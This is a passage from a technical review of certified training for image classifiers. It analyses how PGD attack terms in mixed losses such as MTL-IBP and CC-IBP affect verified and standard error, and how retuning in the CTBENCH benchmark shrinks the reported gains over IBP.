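*CTBENCH* trained and tuned IBP and MTL-IBP in one code base and also attacked the trained networks. We can use its figures to split the verified error into three parts: images that the network misclassifies without an attack, images that it misclassifies only under attack, and images that it classifies correctly under attack but for which robustness is not proved.

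| CIFAR-10 | Training | Misclassified unperturbed | Lost to an attack | Unproved | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 32.51% | 11.39% | 0.11% | 44.01% |
| | MTL-IBP | 21.18% | 11.13% | 3.28% | 35.59% |
| | PGD only | 11.33% | 16.26% | about 72% | about 100% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 51.49% | 13.03% | 0.20% | 64.72% |
| | MTL-IBP | 45.72% | 18.26% | 0.61% | 64.59% |
| | PGD only | 21.29% | 42.78% | about 36% | about 100% |

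At 2/255, MTL-IBP's verified error is 8.42 points lower than IBP's, almost entirely because it classifies unperturbed images better. Its error on those images is 11.33 points lower, while the share lost to attacks barely changes and the share that survives the attack but can't be verified is 3.17 points higher. The IBP network has almost no images in this last group, so even a perfect verifier could lower its verified error by only 0.11 points. Nearly all of its verified error comes from images it misclassifies, with or without an attack, which fits the over-regularisation account.

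At 8/255 the standard error also falls, by 5.77 points, but attacks succeed on 5.23 points more of the images. The verified error falls by only 0.13 points, well within the variation between runs. Most of the newly correct images are probably classified correctly only when unperturbed.

IBP's restrictions may also help more at large radii. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* found that, at large radii on CIFAR-10, pure IBP withstood attacks better than 10-step PGD training when the network was shallow and the training schedule was long. In the table, the IBP and PGD-only networks each get about 64% of images wrong at 8/255, counting both ordinary mistakes and successful attacks, so the attack term has much less real robustness to recover than at 2/255.

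### Changing the weight of the attack

If over-regularisation is the cause, lowering α should first reduce the verified error and then raise it again once the bounds become too loose for the verifier. De Palma and colleagues varied α for their three losses and tested the networks on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. As α increased, the standard error rose steadily. The IBP-verified error generally fell, except for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at 8/255. The branch-and-bound verified error changed less regularly, and in some cases fell and then rose.

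At 8/255, the best balance between standard error and completely verified error was near α = 0.5 for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP. At 2/255, it was near 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and near 0.1 for Exp-IBP. For SABR, α is the relative size of the small box. De Palma and colleagues also repeated training for some settings and tested the resulting networks on all 10,000 images with branch and bound.

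| CIFAR-10 | Loss | α | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.003 | 18.07% | 38.88% |
| | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 20.05% | 36.30% |
| | SABR | 0.003 | 18.52% | 39.99% |
| | SABR | 0.01 | 20.31% | 36.67% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 46.38% | 64.89% |
| | CC-IBP | 0.7 | 48.55% | 64.71% |
| | SABR | 0.4 | 42.77% | 66.53% |
| | SABR | 0.7 | 48.05% | 64.99% |

All the 2/255 rows have a far lower verified error than pure IBP, but α = 0.003 is already too low for these two losses. At 8/255, reducing α lowers the standard error but does not improve the verified error.

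The choice of verifier matters in the way this explanation predicts. For the published mixed-loss networks, branch and bound makes a very large difference at 2/255, where IBP certifies nothing, but very little difference at 8/255. The pattern is milder on MNIST. For CC-IBP, branch and bound lowered the verified error from 5.70% to 1.57% at ε = 0.1, but only from 7.78% to 6.54% at ε = 0.3. De Palma and colleagues argue that a less precise verifier calls for a larger α, since training must then produce bounds that the verifier can use.

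In two experiments with distillation, certified results were best at an intermediate setting. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* varied how strongly a student had to imitate its PGD-trained teacher at 2/255. Stronger imitation steadily lowered the standard error, while the verified error fell and then rose. The verified error began to rise at a weaker level of imitation with the quicker verifiers than with branch and bound. Melis and colleagues tried eight values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As α fell, certified accuracy improved up to a point and then dropped sharply.

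These experiments test the causal effect of the mixture, because the experimenters changed a setting and retrained, but they don't isolate the effect of the attack. Lowering α puts more weight on the attack and less on the bound, so either change could be responsible.

### Replacing the attack with the original image

A better test keeps a mixed loss but computes its attack term on the unperturbed image. De Palma and colleagues ran this ablation too:

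| CIFAR-10 | Loss | With attack: standard error | With attack: verified error | Without attack: standard error | Without attack: verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 19.91% | 36.22% | 17.88% | 61.20% |
| | MTL-IBP | 19.89% | 36.76% | 18.78% | 63.91% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 46.29% | 64.73% | 42.05% | 66.79% |
| | MTL-IBP | 46.65% | 64.56% | 44.38% | 66.38% |

The attack lowers the verified error by 25 to 27 points at 2/255 and by about two points at 8/255. Relaxing IBP is therefore not enough by itself. The ordinary loss also relaxes IBP and gives an even lower standard error, but it doesn't train the network to withstand perturbations. In the hand-worked network, the ordinary loss at x = 0 doesn't depend on a or b, so it doesn't keep them below 1.5.

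The ablation probably understates what the attack contributes, because De Palma and colleagues raised α in the runs without attacks to make those networks easier to verify, which should help those runs. The values they list, 0.05 for CC-IBP and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, would be increases only at 2/255, where the usual values are 0.01 and 0.004. Removing the attack also changes the averages that batch normalisation uses.

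### Tightness, unstable ReLUs and sparsity

If over-regularisation is the problem, its effects should be visible in the trained networks. One possible sign is low propagation tightness, which is the width of the true output range divided by the width of IBP's range. It is 1 when the IBP bounds are exact and near 0 when they are very loose. To make the true range computable, the ReLU network is replaced with a linear one near each input. In the linear example above, the tightness is 2ε/4ε = 0.5.

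*CTBENCH* compared tightness with certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy consistently had the loosest bounds, and the best had a tightness close to 0. At the large radii, tightness was much higher overall and no longer predicted certified accuracy well, as networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

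*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* found that all IBP-based methods make the bounds tighter, while methods that don't use IBP do not. It also found that tightness depends more on the size of the region a method propagates than on the radius it aims to certify. This helps explain why SABR works at small radii, since its small boxes constrain the weights less.

The number of unstable ReLUs is a more direct measure of how much work branch and bound must do. *CTBENCH* estimated it by adding random noise to each image 50 times and counting the ReLUs that switched on or off. This count is a lower bound on the true number, but for certified networks it was close to the upper bound from IBP. On MNIST, both adversarial and certified training left far fewer unstable ReLUs than ordinary training. At ε = 0.1, IBP left about a third as many as EDAC, a stronger variant of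 adversarial training. Training on attacks therefore helps make a network verifiable, but it isn't enough by itself.

The results for sparsity fit the explanation less well. IBP can tighten its bounds by switching neurons off, so one might expect a less restricted network to keep more of them active. *CTBENCH* measured the share of neurons active on unperturbed images, which was 42.99% for an MNIST network with ordinary training. At ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP and still had better standard and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they kept more active than IBP did. On CIFAR-10, no certified method kept more neurons active at the large radius. Inactive neurons are therefore a poor sign of over-regularisation.

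These measurements show only correlations, because the networks came from different training methods, which may have changed tightness and accuracy separately. The closest causal test is the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues, which confirms that unstable ReLUs make verification harder, but not that looser bounds improve accuracy.

### The early IBP network doesn't fit

The over-regularisation account predicts that attacks help most at small radii and with a complete verifier. The network that Gowal and colleagues trained with an undisclosed PGD loss fits neither prediction, because its gain of about five points came at 8/255 and was just as large under IBP verification.

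The standard error also moved in the wrong direction. Relaxing the IBP loss should have lowered it, but it rose by 2.60 points when the PGD loss was added, if the comparison network without PGD is the one from the earlier version of the paper.

The attack may have replaced some of the ordinary loss instead of some of the certified loss, and this explanation fits better. The hand-worked network shows why this matters. At a = b = 1, pure certified training pushes each weight down with a gradient of 0.62. If half the loss weight goes to the ordinary loss at x = 0, the gradient falls to 0.31, but if that half goes to an attack that ends equally often at 1 and −1, the average gradient is 0.41.

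Adding an attack therefore loosens the bounds if it displaces the certified loss and tightens them if it displaces the ordinary loss. In the second case the benefit can show up under IBP verification as well. The published changes at 8/255 follow this pattern:

| Change at 8/255 | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| From pure IBP to MTL-IBP (*CTBENCH*) | −5.77 points | −0.13 points |
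| From ordinary loss to attack, in CC-IBP (De Palma and colleagues) | +4.24 points | −2.06 points |
| From ordinary loss to attack, in MTL-IBP (De Palma and colleagues) | +2.27 points | −1.82 points |
| From no PGD loss to a PGD loss, in the early IBP network | +2.60 points | −5.08 points |

The early network resembles the two middle rows, where the standard error rises and the verified error falls. The verified error falls by only about two points in those rows, but the early network may also have benefited from longer training. The results in those rows also use branch and bound, so they don't show that the verified error would fall under IBP.

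*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* gives some evidence that training on attacks could lower the verified error. In networks trained only on attacks, with no bound in the loss, the IBP loss fell as the number of attack steps increased. With 5 or 10 PGD steps, it also fell as the radius grew. The proposed reason is that multi-step attacks make a network more nearly linear around each image, which tightens its bounds. These were deeper networks trained on a short schedule, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings.

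Replacing the ordinary loss is therefore the most plausible explanation for the early gain. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has published the full loss that Gowal and colleagues used.

### Optimisation and overfitting

Attacks might also help early in training, when IBP bounds are very loose, by providing a more useful gradient. This could bring the network to a region where the bounds work, which would explain a gain at any radius and under any verifier. But De Palma and colleagues kept α fixed throughout each run, so their ablations can't separate help early in training from a better objective at the end. A run that dropped the attack halfway through would be more informative.

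Optimisation affects whether a mixed loss works. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* tried mixed losses at 8/255 on a deep residual network, with a short schedule and without the usual gradual increase in radius. MTL-IBP reached almost no IBP-certified accuracy at any α, while Exp-IBP reached nearly 20%. In tests on small networks, when the network was deep, the MTL-IBP loss either was unaffected by the bounds or exploded with them. The two losses behaved much more alike when the network was shallow. This is evidence that the form of the mixture can make training fail, but not that attacks improve the optimisation path.

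Training on bounds can also help training on attacks. In the same study, training on a simple single-step attack at 8/255 failed suddenly about halfway through, and adding IBP through either MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the failure. De Palma and colleagues had suspected this effect in their own experiments, and it may be one reason single-step attacks are good enough for most mixed losses.

The evidence is mostly against another possible explanation, that attacks act like data augmentation and reduce overfitting. Training on attacked images instead of unperturbed ones raises the standard error on test images, whereas reducing ordinary overfitting should lower it. The L1 penalties in De Palma and colleagues' recipes also suggest that the bounds regularise more than the attacks do. The recipes use a penalty of 0 or 0.0000001 at 8/255, where the certified loss has half the weight, and 0.000003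 or 0.000004 at 2/255, where the attack dominates. De Palma and colleagues chose these values by tuning, so this is only a correlation.

*CTBENCH* found strong overfitting in certified training with published settings, and increased the weight penalty until training and validation performance roughly matched. Training on attacks evidently hadn't eliminated the overfitting, but it could still reduce overfitting of robustness in particular, which standard error doesn't measure.

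### When the attack term hurts

When IBP is the final verifier, a loss dominated by attacks is a bad choice at small radii. Someone who needs quick certificates would do better with pure IBP or a much larger α.

Even with a complete verifier, the gain disappears if α is too small. At the extreme, α = 0, training is purely adversarial. *CTBENCH* gave its verifier 1,000 seconds per image for such networks, and the verifier certified none of the first ten images in any setting, although 72.41% of CIFAR-10 test images withstood attacks at 2/255. The networks may be robust on many of those images but have too many unstable ReLUs for branch and bound to finish in time.

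Ten images are a small sample, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* tested 500. The verifier certified no images for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255, an even worse result than at 2/255. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, however, it certified 17.4% of the images for the teacher, compared with 32.6% for the student. Melis and colleagues also report that their TinyImageNet teacher failed on all of the first ten images, but a network with 17.4% certified accuracy would do so about 15% of the time. Adversarial training alone can therefore produce some certifiable robustness at very small radii, though much less than a mixed loss does.

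## What does the PGD column in a results table measure?

The PGD column comes from attacks on the finished network, so it doesn't show whether the network was trained on attacks. A paper can use PGD for training, testing, both or neither. Gowal and colleagues trained their adversarially trained networks with 7 steps of PGD and tested them with 200 steps and 10 restarts. The printed CROWN-IBP loss contains no attack, but Zhang and colleagues tested their networks with 200 steps of PGD. SABR trains on PGD attacks, but a table of its standard and verified errors has no PGD column.

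These are some of the results that Gowal and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.66% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Adversarial training, their own run | 20.33% | 75.95% | – |
| Linear relaxations (Wong and colleagues' method), their own run | 71.03% | 78.14% | 79.21% |
| IBP | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |
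| Adversarial training, best published result | 12.70% | 52.96% | – |

### Between the attack and the proof

The IBP network's verified error is 2.73 points above its PGD error, a difference of 273 test images. PGD found no harmful perturbation of these images, and the verifier did not prove that there is none. PGD may have missed a perturbation for some of them, as it did with the "eight" on MNIST. For others, the network may be robust, but the verifier ran out of time.

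The mixed-integer solver is complete, so if it had finished on all 273 images, PGD would have missed a perturbation on every one. Gowal and colleagues don't report the number of time-outs on CIFAR-10, so we don't know how many of the 273 images the solver finished.

The split is known for the network that Xiao and colleagues trained with their stability penalty. PGD missed at least 4.04 percentage points of real errors, and only 2.47 points remained unsettled.

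The gap also matters when comparing verified errors. The best CROWN-IBP network's verified error is 1.50 points lower than the published IBP network's. Their PGD errors are almost the same, at 65.42% and 65.23%, so the difference comes from a narrower gap. The CROWN-IBP network is easier to verify with IBP, but these figures don't show that it is more robust.

### A dash in the verified column

A dash means that Gowal and colleagues could not prove a bound below the trivial 100% within their time limit. It doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. The ordinary network has 100.00% in that column instead of a dash because PGD successfully attacked it on every test image.

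The table shows only that the adversarially trained network's true robust error lies between 75.95% and 100%. A stronger attack could raise the lower end of this range but not lower the upper end.

Two rows can still be compared rigorously, but only if one network's verified error is below the other's PGD error on the same test set and at the same radius. The first network is then certainly more robust. The IBP network is more robust than the paper's own adversarially trained network by this test, because 67.96% is below 75.95%. The test does not settle the comparison with the best published adversarially trained network, whose true error could be anywhere from 52.96% to 100%. At 2/255 the comparison is also undecided, because the adversarially trained network has a PGD error of 42.01% and a dash for verified error, while the IBP network's true error is between 45.09% and 49.98%.

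In Gowal and colleagues' results on ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the adversarially trained network has a PGD error of 70.03% at 1/255, compared with 90.88% for the IBP network. The verified error column can mislead a reader who looks at nothing else into choosing the IBP network, because it lists 93.87% for that network and only a dash for the adversarially trained one. The IBP network is proven robust on about 6% of the images, while the adversarially trained network withstands the attack on about 30%, without proof.

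### How much a stronger attack finds

In a footnote, Gowal and colleagues give a PGD error of 60.1% for "our large model" at 8/255, using 20 steps and no restarts. Their appendix identifies the network with the 65.23% error as the IBP model with the "large" architecture, and the footnote compares IBP with adversarial training, so both figures very probably describe the same network. In that case, the stronger attack found 5.1 points more errors in unchanged weights. (If the footnote is left over from the earlier version of the paper, whose IBP network had a PGD error of 64.53%, the difference is 4.4 points.)

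The 52.96% for the best published adversarially trained network also comes from 20 steps without restarts. The comparable IBP figure is therefore 60.1%, and adversarial training is 7.1 points better. Comparing 52.96% with 65.23%, as a reader of the table might, overstates the difference by about five points.

Researchers now often test with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that maximise different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. The settings are fixed, so a poor choice of step size can't weaken the test. An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining attacks helps because some networks defeat one kind of attack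 almost completely, and attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images.

For the IBP network, even a perfect attack could raise the error from 65.23% to at most 67.96%.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* reports the lowest AutoAttack error among the published CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP networks in each setting. At 8/255 that error is 63.50%, and the three networks' verified errors range from 64.56% to 64.96%, so each network's AutoAttack and verified errors differ by less than 1.5 points. At 2/255 the lowest AutoAttack error is 30.67%, at least 5.5 points below any of the verified errors. The share of inputs that are neither successfully attacked nor verified is much larger at this smaller radius, even with branch and bound.

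*CTBENCH* uses different attacks for different rows of the same column. It tests adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack and certified networks with PGD combined with a branch-and-bound verifier's search for perturbations. The two tests are about equally strong, though the second is slightly stronger on certified networks, so small differences between the two groups of rows mean little.

### Does IBP rival adversarial training under attack?

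Gowal and colleagues described IBP as competitive with adversarial training because its PGD error at 8/255 was 10.72 points lower. The undisclosed PGD loss makes this claim harder to interpret. If the IBP network also trained on attacks, the comparison is between training on attacks alone and training on both attacks and bounds, and some of the IBP network's resistance to PGD may come from the attacks.

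Zhang and colleagues reran IBP with a loss that, as printed, has no attack term. Under 200-step PGD, their errors were between 68.14% and 68.96%, about three points worse than the published network but about seven points better than the baseline's 75.95%. So IBP could beat this particular baseline without training on attacks.

The weakness of the baseline is a bigger problem. The next table lists adversarially trained networks at 8/255:

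| Source of the result | Training | Test attack | Standard error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, own run | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 200 steps, 10 restarts | 20.33% | 75.95% |
| Gowal and colleagues, best published | PGD | PGD, 20 steps, no restarts | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| *CTBENCH* | PGD | AutoAttack | 21.29% | 64.07% |
| *CTBENCH* | EDAC | AutoAttack | 21.05% | 57.52% |
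| *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | 22.93% | 59.86% |

The last three rows use CNN7, which has the same number of convolutional and fully connected layers as the "large" network in the first row, so network size is unlikely to explain why the first row is 12 to 18 points worse. A weaker test attack is also unlikely to explain it. Overfitting is a plausible cause. Gowal and colleagues suspected it in their large adversarially trained MNIST network, which did worse than their medium one. Adversarially trained networks are known to lose robustness on test images when they overfit. The CIFAR-10 run used IBP's learning rate schedule, which lasted 3,200 epochs.

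IBP's advantage at 8/255 disappears against better baselines. In *CTBENCH*, IBP matches PGD training and is seven points worse than EDAC. Gowal and colleagues limited their claim to the network sizes they had tried.

An appendix of *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* gives different figures for these results than the original table, so readers may want to check the original. The appendix lists accuracy under attack as 34.77% for PGD training and 24.95% for IBP, but Gowal and colleagues report 24.05% for PGD training and 34.77% for IBP.

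### When training on a weak attack fails

Attack strength matters in training too. Basic FGSM takes one step of size ε from the original image, so it usually lands on a corner of the box. Training with it is much faster than training with multi-step PGD, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays accurate under the single-step attack while its accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to almost zero.

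A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let x = 0 and ε = 1, and suppose the margin is 1 at −1, 0 and 1 but dips to −1 at 0.5. The loss gradient at 0 points towards the dip, but a full FGSM step goes past it to 1, where the loss is only 0.313, compared with 1.313 at 0.5. PGD with smaller steps can find the dip, but FGSM training uses only the loss at 1, so it doesn't penalise the dip. Catastrophic overfitting is closely linked to this kind of curvature, where the gradient at the image poorly predicts the loss elsewhere in the box.

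Adding random noise to FGSM helps. RS-FGSM starts at a random point in the box and takes a step of 1.25ε. N-FGSM draws its starting point from a box twice as wide, takes a step of ε and doesn't project the result back into the original box. Both take about as long as FGSM, but even N-FGSM can fail at large radii.

Testing with the same single-step attack would not reveal the failure. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, an 18-layer residual network trained with FGSM at 24/255 had no robustness to PGD by the third epoch, although its accuracy on the training images under FGSM was high.

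The study also trained CNN7 on De Palma and colleagues' single-step attack alone, to test their suspicion that the bounds had prevented this failure in the published expressive-loss networks. At 8/255, the AutoAttack error was 100%, compared with 63.50% for the best network also trained on bounds. At 2/255, there was no collapse, and the error was 25.54%, about five points lower than the best certified network's. The bounds therefore prevented a collapse at 8/255 but probably made the networks somewhat less resistant to attacks at 2/255.

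### Certified training tuned to resist attacks

Researchers usually tune certified training for the lowest verified error. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* instead tunes it for the lowest AutoAttack error in its main experiments. These use Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the adversarial and certified losses, with N-FGSM as the attack. The baselines are N-FGSM alone and PGD training with 5 or 10 steps.

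The next table gives average errors over five runs of CNN7 on CIFAR-10. Training lasted 160 epochs, and the radius increased gradually over the first 80.

| Training | AutoAttack error, 8/255 | AutoAttack error, 16/255 | AutoAttack error, 24/255 | Standard error, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 62.24% | 92.87% | 99.77% | 42.54% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 62.68% | 81.81% | 88.53% | 50.69% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 59.86% | 78.87% | 84.86% | 60.01% |
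| Exp-IBP | 61.56% | 79.28% | 85.21% | 76.97% |
| IBP | 70.57% | 78.28% | 83.27% | 76.49% |

Exp-IBP beat 5-step PGD training at all three radii, although its own attack takes only one step, but it did not beat 10-step PGD training at any of them. When Exp-IBP used 5-step PGD as its attack at 24/255, its error fell to 83.55%, lower than that of 10-step PGD training.

Pure IBP was the worst method at 8/255 and the best at 16/255 and 24/255. Its lead at 16/255 is within the variation between runs, but its lead at 24/255 is clearer. At 24/255, IBP's own bounds certified 16.56% of the images, so its verified error was 83.44%. That is below the 84.86% AutoAttack error of 10-step PGD, so the IBP networks were more robust on average, and no stronger attack could reverse the result.

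This robustness came with lower accuracy on unperturbed images. At 24/255 the IBP networks misclassified about three quarters of them, compared with 60% for 10-step PGD, and both error rates are too high for most applications. Exp-IBP did better on this measure at 8/255, with a standard error of 23.70%, but there it used α = 0.005 and IBP certified none of the images. The published Exp-IBP network for the same radius, which was tuned for certification, used α = 0.5. The same loss can therefore need a very different α for resisting attacks than for producing certificates.

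The results also depend on the network's depth. On a 30-epoch schedule at 24/255, Exp-IBP matched 10-step PGD on a five-layer network, with errors of 84.74% and 84.72%. On the 18-layer residual network, its error was about two points higher than that of 10-step PGD (86.33% versus 84.17%), though still lower than that of 5-step PGD. IBP bounds grow with depth. Before training, the average IBP loss was about 10,000 on the five-layer network and about 2 × 10¹⁶ on the residual one. Reducing such loose bounds probably lowers accuracy more.

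ForwAbs, another method in the study, avoids computing the full IBP bounds, so it needs only one extra pass through the network instead of two. It adds a penalty to the adversarial loss. To compute the penalty, it multiplies the width of the input box by the absolute values of each layer's weights in turn, ignoring the ReLUs. This measure is looser than IBP, giving an output width of 4 on the hand-worked network, compared with 2 for IBP. On CNN7 with the long schedule, ForwAbs had an AutoAttack error of 85.61% at 24/255, close to Exp-IBP's, and a standard error of 69.85%, lower than Exp-IBP's.

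None of this carried over well to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With the long schedule at 24/255, AutoAttack error was 96.75% for Exp-IBP and 96.22% for IBP, compared with 93.85% for 10-step PGD. On the residual network, the certified methods prevented catastrophic overfitting but lost robustness at smaller radii, partly because the experiment reused settings tuned for 24/255. ELLE, a penalty that makes the loss closer to linear around each image, did much better there. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, N-FGSM never collapsed, but adding bounds through MTL-IBP made it collapse at 12/255.

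## How much reported progress remains when every method is tuned alike?

Two rows of a results table can differ in more than the use of a PGD loss. They may also come from different verifiers, training radii, schedules or architectures, or use batch normalisation differently, and one row may report the best of several runs. Some of these differences have effects about as large as the five-point gap between the early IBP results with and without a PGD loss. When two large studies retrained the main methods under common conditions, some of the published gains almost vanished and others survived.

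### What else differs between two rows

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) provide the best measurements for plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. IBP training took up to 3,200 epochs at the time, and they traced this to two problems. Common weight initializations make the intervals widen quickly from the start, by a factor of about 45 in one large layer. Training also switches off so many ReLUs that part of the network goes unused.

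To solve the first problem, they calculated how much an average interval grows in a layer whose neurons each have n inputs. The growth factor is n/2 times the average absolute weight. If the weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), so choosing σ = √(2π)/n makes the factor 1. They also put batch normalisation after every layer and introduced the penalties on wide intervals and unbalanced ReLUs that SABR and the expressive losses later adopted.

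The loss as printed contains no attack, so the results show how much the other differences matter. All errors in the next table come from IBP verification at 8/255.

| Change | Verified error before | Verified error after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule: from 70 to 160 epochs | 68.81% | 65.58% | −3.23 points |
| Batch normalisation: from none to every layer | 69.43% | 67.01% | −2.42 points |
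| New initial weights and penalties | 67.01% | 65.58% | −1.43 points |
| Architecture: from ResNeXt to CNN7 | 66.91% | 65.58% | −1.33 points |
| Selection: from the mean of five runs to the best | 65.58% | 65.03% | −0.55 points |

These effects depend on one another. In a 70-epoch schedule, batch normalisation lowers the verified error by only 0.30 points. Together, the effects outweigh that of the PGD loss. The mean verified error of 65.58% is 2.86 points below the published IBP result of 68.44%, which used PGD attacks in training and twenty times as many epochs. Shi and colleagues include that result in their table and footnote its additional PGD training.

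The schedule seems to have a similar effect. The shorter 8/255 run that Gowal and colleagues mention ended 3.74 points above their full run, though the PGD loss may account for part of the difference.

The choice of verifier can matter even more. For the IBP networks of Gowal and colleagues, switching from IBP to mixed-integer programming lowered the verified error by 5.90 points at 2/255, but by only 0.48 points at 8/255. The effect also depends on how the network was trained, so changing the verifier can reverse a ranking. In *CTBENCH*, when CROWN-IBP is the verifier at 2/255, the CROWN-IBP network has the lowest verified error (45.14%) and the MTL-IBP network has the highest (76.69%). With branch and bound, the MTL-IBP network has the lowest verified error (35.59%), and the CROWN-IBP network has 42.89%.

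The choice between MN-BaB and OVAL, the branch-and-bound verifiers that most of these papers use, hardly matters. They disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. The time limit also matters less than one might expect, since Kaulen and colleagues cut it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and still identified most of the same best configurations.

The effect of the training radius is harder to estimate. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at four radii and reported the best one for each test radius. The network trained at 0.2 did best at a test radius of 0.1, and the one trained at 0.4 did best at 0.2 and 0.3. In *CTBENCH*, SABR did best at a test radius of 2/255 when trained at 3/255, while IBP and MTL-IBP did best when trained at 2/255. Neither of the two retuning studies reports CIFAR-10 runs that differ only in training radius.

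### One code base for every method

Yuhao Mao, Stefan Balauca and Martin Vechev built *CTBENCH* to remove these differences. It covers IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP, with PGD training and EDAC for comparison. Every network is a CNN7 with batch normalisation. Every method trains for 70 epochs on MNIST, 160 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 240 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 160 on TinyImageNet. The verifier tries IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, and then MN-BaB for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

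For each method, the team ran a grid search over the L1 penalty on the weights, the weight of the ordinary loss (from 0 to 0.3), the training radius at 2/255, and method-specific settings such as α in MTL-IBP. They mostly kept the published value for the size of SABR's small box.

Attacks during training start from three random points. They take 8 steps on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 10 steps at 8/255 and one step on TinyImageNet. The team found that longer attacks lowered MTL-IBP's certified accuracy, so that method instead uses one step everywhere except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where it takes 8 steps in a box twice the usual width.

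*CTBENCH* also corrects two faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Some programs split a large batch into pieces to save memory and computed the averages for each piece separately. Others used one set of averages for the ordinary loss and another for the attack, so the two losses effectively came from different networks. *CTBENCH* computes the averages once per batch, from the unperturbed images.

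The team says nobody can fully separate these corrections from the tuning, because the corrections made new settings usable. In the one example they give, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, nearly all of the gain came from tuning. The published verified error was 6.90%, the same settings in the new code gave 6.82%, and tuning reduced it to 6.20%.

The next table compares the results as first published with the retuned ones, converted from accuracies to errors:

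| Benchmark | Method | Standard error, published | Standard error, retuned | Verified error, published | Verified error, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 33.16% | 32.51% | 47.15% | 44.01% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.48% | 32.40% | 46.03% | 42.89% |
| | SABR | 20.76% | 22.14% | 37.16% | 36.39% |
| | TAPS | 24.91% | 25.56% | 38.44% | 38.73% |
| | MTL-IBP | 19.89% | 21.18% | 36.76% | 35.59% |
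| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 51.06% | 51.49% | 65.03% | 64.72% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 53.71% | 51.75% | 66.62% | 67.41% |
| | SABR | 47.62% | 47.29% | 64.87% | 64.66% |
| | TAPS | 50.24% | 50.04% | 64.90% | 64.75% |
| | MTL-IBP | 46.65% | 45.72% | 64.56% | 64.59% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 74.08% | 73.23% | 82.13% | 80.18% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 74.38% | 71.56% | 82.07% | 77.86% |
| | SABR | 71.15% | 69.42% | 79.54% | 79.04% |
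| | TAPS | 71.66% | 71.36% | 79.18% | 78.42% |
| | MTL-IBP | 62.44% | 64.03% | 73.91% | 72.27% |

IBP gained more from retuning than the newer methods did at 2/255, which suggests that earlier papers had compared themselves with a weak baseline. The lead of the best PGD-using method over IBP therefore shrank on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Lead in verified error, published | Lead, retuned | Share of the lead that remains |
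|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 0.44 points | 0.26 points | 59% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.15 points | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points | 28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points | 96% |

At the two larger radii, the remaining progress is too small to mean much. Across three random seeds, MTL-IBP beat IBP at 8/255 by an average of 0.24 points, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.28 points. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the leads are far larger than this variation.

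Random seeds also complicate the comparison with the published results. The team says earlier papers ran three seeds and reported the best, while the retuned results in the table come from one fixed seed. It also says most of its improvements exceed three standard deviations, but this does not hold at 8/255, where the three-seed averages for SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP are slightly worse than the published results.

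The methods also certify mostly the same images. At 8/255, each of the six certifies about a third of the CIFAR-10 test set. All six certify the same 22.68%, and all six fail to certify another 52.06%. If the methods succeeded and failed independently, these shares would be 0.18% and 7.66%. Some images are evidently hard for every method, which may help explain why the choice of method matters so little at this radius.

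### Tuned for certified accuracy alone

Retuning also raised some of the standard errors. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's verified error fell by 1.17 points, but its standard error rose by 1.29. SABR's verified error fell by 0.77 points, and its standard error rose by 1.38. If both errors count equally, neither method improved overall.

Kaulen and colleagues criticise *CTBENCH*, arguing that its tuning aimed at a single trade-off that often favoured certified accuracy, at a marked cost in standard accuracy on some benchmarks. A ranking of single networks then depends on which trade-off each team chose.

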